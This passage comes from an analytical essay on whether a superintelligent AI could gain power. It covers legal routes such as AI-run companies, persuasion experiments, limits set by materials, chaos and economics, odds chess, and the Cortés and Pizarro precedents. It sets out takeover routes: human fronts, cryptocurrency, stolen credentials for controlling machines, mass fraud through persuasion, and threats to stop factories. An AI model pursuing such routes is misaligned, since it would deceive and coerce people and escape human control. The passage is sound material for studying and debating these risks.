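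An AI could gain more freedom by running a company, since the company is already a legal person. AI Frontiers points out that the four state laws do not address whether a nonperson can run a corporation. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that Delaware is exploring a type of company run solely by an AI agent. Hoel and Aguirre oppose the idea and think it would in practice give the agent a corporation's rights.

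Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill for "non-human corporations" in June 2026, but even these would need people. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The bill also requires a human administrator and makes the company liable for damage its AI causes, according to *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* (The News International, 2026).

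Without a company, an AI could use a human front, someone who opens the account and signs the papers. The front could then keep the money, and the AI couldn't sue. But an AI that kept earning would have some hold over the front, who would lose next month's income by stealing this month's. Cryptocurrency partly removes the need for a front, since any person or program that knows the right secret number can spend the coins. But a seller of machine tools may want to know who the customer is, and the large exchanges that turn coins into dollars check identities.

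An AI that tried to command force would have similar difficulties. It has no rank that soldiers recognise, so it would have to work through an officer, impersonate one or use machines. Machines respond to whoever has the right credentials, which is one form of keyholder power, and credentials can be stolen.

### Farrell and Shalizi on institutions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi class AI with markets and bureaucracies as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. They think it is a mistake to treat large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they reject the picture used so far, in which the AI is an outsider trying to get into human institutions.

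Farrell and Shalizi start from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's point that people with limited minds have to manage a complicated world. Large societies do this with simplified summaries such as prices and census categories, which Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings. Every summary leaves something out, and what it omits can make some people richer at others' expense. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with poor until the mixture barely qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt they were losing money but found it hard to explain how.

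A language model is also a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Its developers train it to do well on average, so it tends to do worse in rare or new situations.

Farrell and Shalizi argue that such systems cannot replace bureaucracy. Officials often have to choose between aims that have no common measure. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An optimiser needs a quantity to maximise, and choosing that quantity is the political problem the officials were trying to solve. People also adapt to any system used to judge them. Chinese provincial officials whose superiors judged them by economic growth found ways to inflate the figures. If an AI wrote the reports instead, officials could doctor the documents it read.

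They contrast this with the hope that AI will let leaders do without cooperative subordinates. They quote Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, imagining a chief executive who says "jump" and thousands or even millions of AI agents that ask how high. They tentatively bet that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

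This is a good argument against the idea that a clever enough AI would make politics unnecessary, but a weaker one against an AI gaining power within politics. Human officials can't optimise these trade-offs either. Manufacturers followed the War Production Board's decisions because they accepted its right to make them, and an AI whose decisions people accepted in the same way wouldn't need a formula. Farrell and Shalizi extend their claim to any plausible descendant of today's AI, arguing that all statistical models do worse in unusual situations. People do too, so in a contest between an AI and people it would matter which did worse.

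### Can an AI talk people into cooperating?

The main reply to this argument is that persuasion can win people's cooperation. Trust and authority depend on what people believe, conversation changes beliefs, and Yudkowsky already counts charisma as a product of the brain. If so, a persuasive enough AI could acquire a bank account, a person to act as its front, or eventually an army.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted the same for forecasting political events, and they think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can do at either task. By trained humans they mean particularly teams, especially those with simple automated tools. They also stress that the persuasion must be against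 self-interest. They objected to an earlier test, which measured whether a model could talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

A large test of persuasion followed in June 2026, with a follow-up in September. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

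The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, competitive debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

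| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the human's group. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, but the AI still moved it 4.1 points more.

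The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. So the experiment is better evidence that producing arguments quickly helps persuade people than that the AI had deep insight into its listeners.

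### What a £1 donation can show

The fourth study measured donations rather than opinions about a policy. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

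This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't acting against one's interest in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. The donor loses less than a pound and may be glad to have given it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 test applies here too, and the sum is only a twentieth as large. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to see whether an AI could persuade people to do something they would clearly regret, such as handing over their savings, and ethically they would then have to reverse the loss. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to the right question because it studies harmful manipulation and tracks people's behaviour as well as their beliefs.

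The results weaken the reason behind the prediction. If trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, an AI couldn't have had more than one and a half times the effect of world-class debaters. The prediction could still be right if the limit is much lower when people have something to lose, since they become suspicious and ask their friends. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

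The contest also differed somewhat from the one Narayanan and Kapoor described. The humans worked alone, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text. A team with a good file of facts could have written much faster, and the debaters seem to have lacked speed.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision after about four and a half months. Fading doesn't matter to someone who needs a single signature, but a ruler's guards have to keep obeying, so an AI might have to keep talking to them. The persuaders and participants in these studies were also strangers to each other. The researchers note that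 AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts, which is the kind of trust Patel has in mind.

Persuasive AI may also add to somebody else's power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they argue for. If both sides in a dispute use equally good systems, their advantages may largely cancel out.

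Even if the prediction about self-interest is right, it may offer limited protection. Suppose a particular fraud works on one person in 2,000. A human who has ten conversations a day would need 200 days, on average, to find one victim. An equally persuasive program that has 20,000 conversations a day would find about ten victims daily. It would first have to reach those people through platforms that try to block automated accounts, but it could fail many times and still find victims.

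This method works when almost anyone will do. One of ten gullible strangers might well open a bank account for an AI. But the plotters in Moscow needed a particular unit to storm a particular building, and the unit's officers had known one another for years and could discuss the order among themselves.

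## Limits set by materials, time and unpredictability

An AI with a bank account, a company and thousands of willing employees would still have to turn its designs into working objects, which takes materials, energy and machines, and usually a long series of failed attempts.

The German chemist Fritz Haber had a good design in July 1909, when he showed the chemical company BASF an apparatus that made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. His catalyst was osmium, and the world had only about a hundred kilograms of it. Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF ran thousands of tests on other materials before settling on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances. The steel reactors then burst after a few days because hot, compressed hydrogen removed carbon from the steel. Carl Bosch solved this by lining them with soft iron and drilling small holes in the outer shell to let the hydrogen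 escape. BASF opened its first ammonia factory in 1913, four years after the demonstration.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't holding back economic growth today. A smart machine might plan a better mousetrap, but he thinks making one takes capabilities that no machine controls. Designers work by trial and error, and he writes that no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how material objects behave in the real world. He thinks the success of software companies has misled people, because software can spread without anyone building and testing a new kind of device.

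Fukuyama is right about how designers work, but his "ever" is too strong. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulations instead. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes an answer that used to take a laboratory months. But both methods can replace new trials only because people had already done many earlier ones. American weapons scientists had data from more than a thousand explosions, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined experimentally.

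His other example is clean water for poor cities, where the engineering is well known and the obstacles are taxpayers, unions and armed gangs that resell water. He concludes that a superintelligent machine would have no way of overcoming these obstacles, but people sometimes do. Ek Sonn Chan took over the waterworks of Phnom Penh in 1993, made powerful customers pay their bills, and extended piped water to most of the city, though he also had government backing and foreign money.

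### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more detailed account of what intelligence needs. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring pilots, and he wants people to ask what similarly limits the returns to intelligence. He suggests five answers.

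| Limit | Amodei's example | What intelligence might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Lack of data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more accelerator results | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Three bodies moving under gravity | Predict only slightly further ahead |
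| Constraints from people | Rules for clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
| Physical law | The speed of light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first and to loosen as the AI finds ways around them. He is especially hopeful about biology, where he credits a few tools and discoveries with more than half of all progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made years earlier.

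His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of the bacterial immune system. He writes that scientists had known about this part since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. The history doesn't support him so well. Researchers noticed some odd repeated DNA in 1987, but nobody knew that it belonged to an immune system. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. They could see the match only because databases of virus genes had grown. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had little to compare the stretches with.

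Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how little of a project's time may go on thinking. Moderna finished the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Most of the remaining time went on manufacturing and trials. In the largest trial, 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. Eleven months was still far quicker than for earlier vaccines, partly because governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, which saved more time than a better design would have.

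### How much extra intelligence is worth

Fukuyama and Amodei disagree about how easily intelligence can make up for a shortage of other things, and economists have a standard formula for questions of this kind. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply it to AI. In a simplified version,

$$Y = \left(0.5\,I^{r} + 0.5\,K^{r}\right)^{1/r},$$

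where $Y$ is output, $I$ is intelligence and $K$ is everything else, such as machines, materials and laboratory time. The number $r$ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$. Below 1, a lot of one input is a poor replacement for the other.

Suppose that both inputs start at 1, so that output is 1 too. If $K$ then stays at 1 while intelligence increases, output changes as follows. (At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the limiting case $\sqrt{I \cdot K}$ takes its place.)

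| Elasticity | Output when $I$ = 10 | Output when $I$ = 1,000 | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a project that takes a year of thinking followed by a year of building. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the first year shrinks to about nine hours, but the project still takes slightly over a year. Output therefore only about doubles, and it can't rise much further until the building speeds up. Doubling $K$ would double output again, to about four times its original level, so a second factory would increase output by about the same factor as the thousandfold gain in intelligence. With an elasticity of 2, people could mostly make up for missing equipment by thinking, as engineers do when they replace a wind tunnel with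 a simulation.

Any elasticity below 1 caps output at $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times its starting level, but that cap can be very high. At an elasticity of 0.9 it is 512, and a thousandfold increase in intelligence raises output only to 17, which leaves plenty of room for further gains. Sceptics therefore have to show that the elasticity is well below 1, not just that intelligence needs materials.

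Kording and Marinescu think it is. They compare intelligence to a recipe, which is useless without a cook, and say they know of no recipe that makes food dramatically more enjoyable. They also think the formula explains why economists and AI experts disagree, since economists implicitly treat the two inputs as complements and AI experts treat them as substitutes.

But Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from research on how manufacturers replace workers with machines, neither of which is the same as intelligence. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether a particular AI should count as 10 or as 1,000, and measuring it on a different scale could change the elasticity. The formula makes clear what the two sides disagree about, but the data needed to settle it don't exist yet. For AI research itself, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)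 reports that some estimates treat computing power and researchers as strict complements, while others treat them as substitutes.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". He writes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

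*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of the economy on this idea, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Its evidence includes the share of American business income going to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. We would expect this fall if computers and the rest of the economy are complements. In the simple formula, if each input earns what it adds to output, intelligence starts with half of all income. After a thousandfold increase in intelligence, its share falls to 0.1 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises to 97 percent if it is 2.

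Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which is impossible in reality. The contrast shows how much depends on when machines take over the last few tasks. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

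Commentators draw different lessons from this work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes the forecast in its title from Jones. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a growth model with bottlenecks in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

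Growth in Jones and Tonetti's model speeds up only gradually because people, who improve slowly, still do some of the work. This matters for the strong conclusion because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking, including deciding which matrix to invert. Its weak links would therefore have to be physical or legal.

Weak links protect people less from an AI that wants to break things than from one that wants to build them, because a single failed link is enough to break a chain. If each of ten links independently has a 10 percent chance of failing under attack, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. Jones warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying the benefits, and gives the example of someone using a superhuman programmer to hack the financial system. An AI that couldn't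 yet build a factory might still have power over factory owners if it could credibly threaten to stop their machines.

### Limits that no mind can remove

Some limits would apply to any intelligence. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, and a better engineer can't shorten that. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They are mainly from Google DeepMind and include Legg and Hutter, who devised the formula for universal intelligence. Roughly, they count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They don't assume that even such a system could cure ageing or build nanobots that reshape matter at will.

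Computation also has limits. Francis Heylighen points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that real decisions involve many variables that affect one another. No computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes. Three hundred yes-or-no variables have about $10^{90}$ combinations, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

But nobody has to check every combination. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to choose from. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, and proved that it is the shortest, using methods that rule out most routes without trying them. Heylighen is right that a perfect choice is usually out of reach, but an AI would be competing with people, who can't compute it either. He accepts that future programs may well make better decisions than people, as long as nobody tries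 to write out all their values as explicit rules.

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, starts at $\delta$ and makes the forecast useless once it reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts

$$T = \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right) \text{ days.}$$

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days, and a million times more accurately by twenty. Similarly, Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated in 2015 that useful weather forecasts had been getting longer by about one day per decade, despite enormous growth in computing power.

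Someone who can intervene doesn't need to predict as far ahead. A spacecraft moving under the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun can follow chaotic paths, so a small push can change its route a great deal. In the early 1980s NASA used this to redirect ISEE-3, an old spacecraft with little fuel left, which flew through the tail of a comet in 1985. The engineers didn't have to forecast the whole journey from the start, because they could keep measuring and correcting. So chaos limits a passive observer much more than someone in a position to act.

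### Delays that thinking can shorten

Other obstacles seem to be fixed by nature but can be removed. Exyte, which builds computer-chip factories, estimates that building one takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Physics is the same in both places, so half of the American construction time must come from differences in permits, working practices and experience.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar delay with electric power. Electricity hardly raised productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned the entire factory around production lines. A more intelligent owner might have thought of the new layout earlier, but would still have needed to have the factory built and the workers retrained.

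Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about errors that harm people. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars crash as freely as AlphaZero lost games. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in medicine and economic policy, where AI would have to learn from experiments on people, and they think societies should refuse to let it run those experiments quickly. This limit depends on people's conscience and their power to enforce it. Amodei notes that an AI with good values would respect it, but an AI that didn't care about the victims might not.

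Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles to further AI progress and pair each with something that might counter it. One obstacle is that research tends to get harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the usual pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI researchers might make up for this by choosing better hypotheses and needing fewer experiments, but even very fast ones would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips. They leave open whether the counters they list would be enough to overcome the obstacles.

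### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion, and anyone can check the forecasting part. They think trained forecasters have little room to improve because events such as elections have a high "irreducible error", meaning unavoidable error due to chance.

The idea can be made exact with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

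$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

A forecast's expected squared error has two parts. The first is irreducible and comes from the unpredictability of the event, while the second comes from the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Skill can reduce only the second. For an event with a probability of 0.8, a perfect forecaster says 0.8 and has an expected squared error of 0.16. Someone who says 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.17, so more skill could reduce it by only 0.01.

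The argument's weakness is that $p$ depends on what a forecaster can find out. If all anyone knows about a group of threatened invasions is that half of them will happen, the best possible score is 0.25. For a forecaster who studies railway traffic and can sort the invasions into those with a 90 percent chance and those with a 10 percent chance, the best possible score is 0.09. People have also misjudged the limit before. In a tournament that an American intelligence agency started in 2011, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year, largely by finding talented amateurs and combining their forecasts.

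AI forecasters have improved quickly. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues reported that their system had an average Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). In the summer of 2025 an AI finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that hundreds of people enter, and in 2026 an AI won one of these contests.

The win is less decisive than it sounds because each Cup has only dozens of questions. Suppose two forecasters answer fifty questions about events that each have a probability of 0.8. If one always says 0.8 and the other always says 0.7, the worse forecaster will still finish ahead about 19 percent of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. The questions also cover more than geopolitics, and a program can update its forecasts at any hour without getting tired.

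Rising from eighth place to first within about a year is harder to attribute to luck and makes the prediction look doubtful. The prediction hasn't clearly failed, because it was mainly about teams with simple automated tools, and people enter the Cup as individuals. "Meaningfully" is also vague, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as overconfidence. A better test would give an AI and a team of experienced forecasters the same few hundred geopolitical questions.

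### Learning more from each experiment

Yudkowsky answered the objection about lack of data in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to change brightness in patterns. People work out that the patterns are frames of a video from another universe, where their own world is being run as a simulation. Years pass between frames, so they have plenty of time to think about each. They deduce the physics of the outside universe from very little data and eventually gain power over its inhabitants. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not yet consider it the most likely theory.

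Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by around one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. The superintelligence might list both theories, but like Amodei's physicists, it would need better instruments to choose between them. Genewein and colleagues doubt that today's kind of AI could even list general relativity. They think a language model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at the theory, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. Their doubt is about systems that learn mainly from human writing, while Yudkowsky's claim is about an ideal reasoner.

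Better thinking can still save many experiments. Suppose a material works only if it contains one particular impurity out of 1,024 candidates, and each test takes a year. Testing one impurity at a time will take about 512 years on average. A cleverer researcher adds half of the candidates to a single batch, sees whether it works, and keeps halving the remaining candidates, which takes ten years. An even cleverer one can finish in one year by preparing ten batches at once, each with a different half of the candidates, chosen so that every impurity would produce a different pattern of successes and failures. But no researcher can do it with fewer than ten batches, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. The scheme also assumes that the impurities don't interfere with one another, but real chemicals often do.

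A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects to Amodei's limits on similar grounds, asking how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of them. The question is fair, but Amodei claims much less than that. He expects an AI to get around many of the limits and disagrees mainly about how long that will take.

### Substitutes, and machines that build machines

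Intelligence can also help people replace a scarce material. BASF did this twice with ammonia. Iron replaced osmium as the catalyst, and ammonia from the finished process then replaced the saltpetre that Germany had been importing from Chile for fertiliser and explosives. When the British navy cut off the supply in the First World War, German factories made explosives from ammonia instead. But some materials have no substitute. Every living cell needs phosphorus, so even the best chemist can't grow wheat without it.

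Machines are more promising, because people can use them to make more machines. Watt thought of his more efficient steam engine in 1765, but nobody could make an accurate enough cylinder for a large one until John Wilkinson developed a new machine for boring cannon in 1774. One of Watt's first commercial engines went to Wilkinson's ironworks in 1776, where it blew air into a furnace that made more iron.

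If an AI could direct this cycle, $K$ would no longer be fixed, and the ceiling in the production function would rise with it. Physics allows the cycle to be fast, since bacteria in warm broth can copy themselves in about twenty minutes. But no factory yet copies itself from raw materials, and an AI building the first one would have to start with machines people own. After that, the speed of copying would matter more than the elasticity. If the stock of machines doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years, while at 3 percent a year that would take more than two centuries.

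## How far skill can make up for a lack of resources

An AI that has to begin with machines other people own starts at a large disadvantage to them, so the strong conclusion depends on how large a disadvantage better thinking can overcome. Chess players can measure this, because a strong player can give odds to a weaker one by removing one of their own pieces before the game.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that being smarter than someone at chess partly means being able to beat them with less. They imagine Magnus Carlsen playing at odds by giving up a rook. The wider the gap in ability, the more pieces he would have to give up for an even game. This was a thought experiment, but chess programs have since played many real games at odds.

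### A million games with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. Volunteers have adapted it to start games with pieces missing, and by December 2025 these versions had played more than a million games online, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, runs them on two computers at home.

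Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world at blitz (fast chess), played three handicap matches against the chess program Leela in 2025. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost 14–2 with an extra knight. He had planned to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win, which he never got. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version of the program. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura also lost with an extra rook, and drew a match with an extra queen at bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz.

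In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 games against the chess engine Leela, which would give up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games by masters and grandmasters at the slowest speed allowed. Only Jeffery Xiong, an elite American grandmaster, won the prize, and he had a losing record on his first day.

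| Leela gives up | Time control | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Nakamura | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Players in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
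| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 17 players at a Jerusalem club | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Xiong | Lost 20–14 |
| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn match |

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the Lenderman match and credits the score to a network trained specially for odds. Superhuman skill at ordinary chess had not been enough in 2020, when Komodo, a program already much stronger than any human, started each game against the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost five games out of six.

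Playing from behind seems to be a skill of its own. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds games than finding the best moves, and that the side with fewer pieces often has to sacrifice a couple of pawns as well to get winning chances. Leela also avoids even exchanges. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8, where the opponent's advantage is 12.5 percent, than by 5 to 4, where it is 25 percent.

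### Where skill stops compensating

Slower games help the humans enormously. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent, and the same relationship can be used to convert a score into a performance rating. Without a rook, the chess engine Leela scored 75 percent in blitz against top players with an average rating of 2714, a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem it scored 71 percent against players with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of only 2321. Leela still moved at blitz speed there, but its opponents each had an hour and a half, plus 30 seconds a move.

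So Leela performed roughly 600 rating points worse when people had time to think. By the rating formula, somebody who would break even with it in slow games could expect to score about 3 percent in fast ones. The true difference may be smaller, because the opponents were different and many of the Jerusalem players were juniors who were probably stronger than their ratings. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Carlsen's rating is above 2800, so on these estimates he should win a slow match in which Leela starts each game without a knight.

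How much skill it takes to make up for missing pieces evidently depends on the conditions, even within chess. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) suggests that one point of material is worth about 70 rating points. A rook counts for 1.6 points more than a knight on its scale, so the difference between starting without a rook and starting without a knight should be 112 rating points. Later estimates for slow games put it at 200.

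Skill also cannot make up for every disadvantage. A player with an extra rook has a winning position, so Leela can avoid defeat only if the opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with more than 90 percent. With only a king left, Leela couldn't beat even a beginner, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

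A cleverer agent that starts with less therefore needs opponents who make mistakes, in a situation where those mistakes do serious damage. People make plenty of mistakes, but the humans who beat Leela left themselves few chances to make them by simplifying the position. People with a large advantage over an AI could try something similar, such as switching it off without waiting to work out what it was planning.

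### What chess leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor think games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they attribute machines' superiority at chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real tasks. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and control the rest themselves. The Jerusalem games partly support this view, since time made such a difference. But most of the players had an extra rook and an hour and a half, and they still lost more than three times as many games as they won.

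They also argue that the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI themselves. Kaufman's prize rules excluded anyone suspected of using a chess program. A grandmaster with an extra knight and an ordinary chess program on his phone would win almost every game. This is a serious objection to using odds chess as a model of conflict between AI and people, although it assumes that people would have an AI of similar ability and could trust its advice.

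Chess is also unusual in that both players can see the whole board, and Leela's developers can let it play from the same starting position as often as they like. A government can keep secrets, and no one can rehearse a conflict with it a million times.

But the rules also restrict the side with fewer pieces. Leela can't persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides or discover a legal move that nobody knew about. People have gained a great deal of power by doing similar things, so judging from chess could lead us to underestimate what skill can do as well as overestimate it.

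### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at their first meeting and soon ruled through him. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that these conquests make it more plausible that a small AI could take over the world without first needing godlike technology or more strength than everybody else combined.

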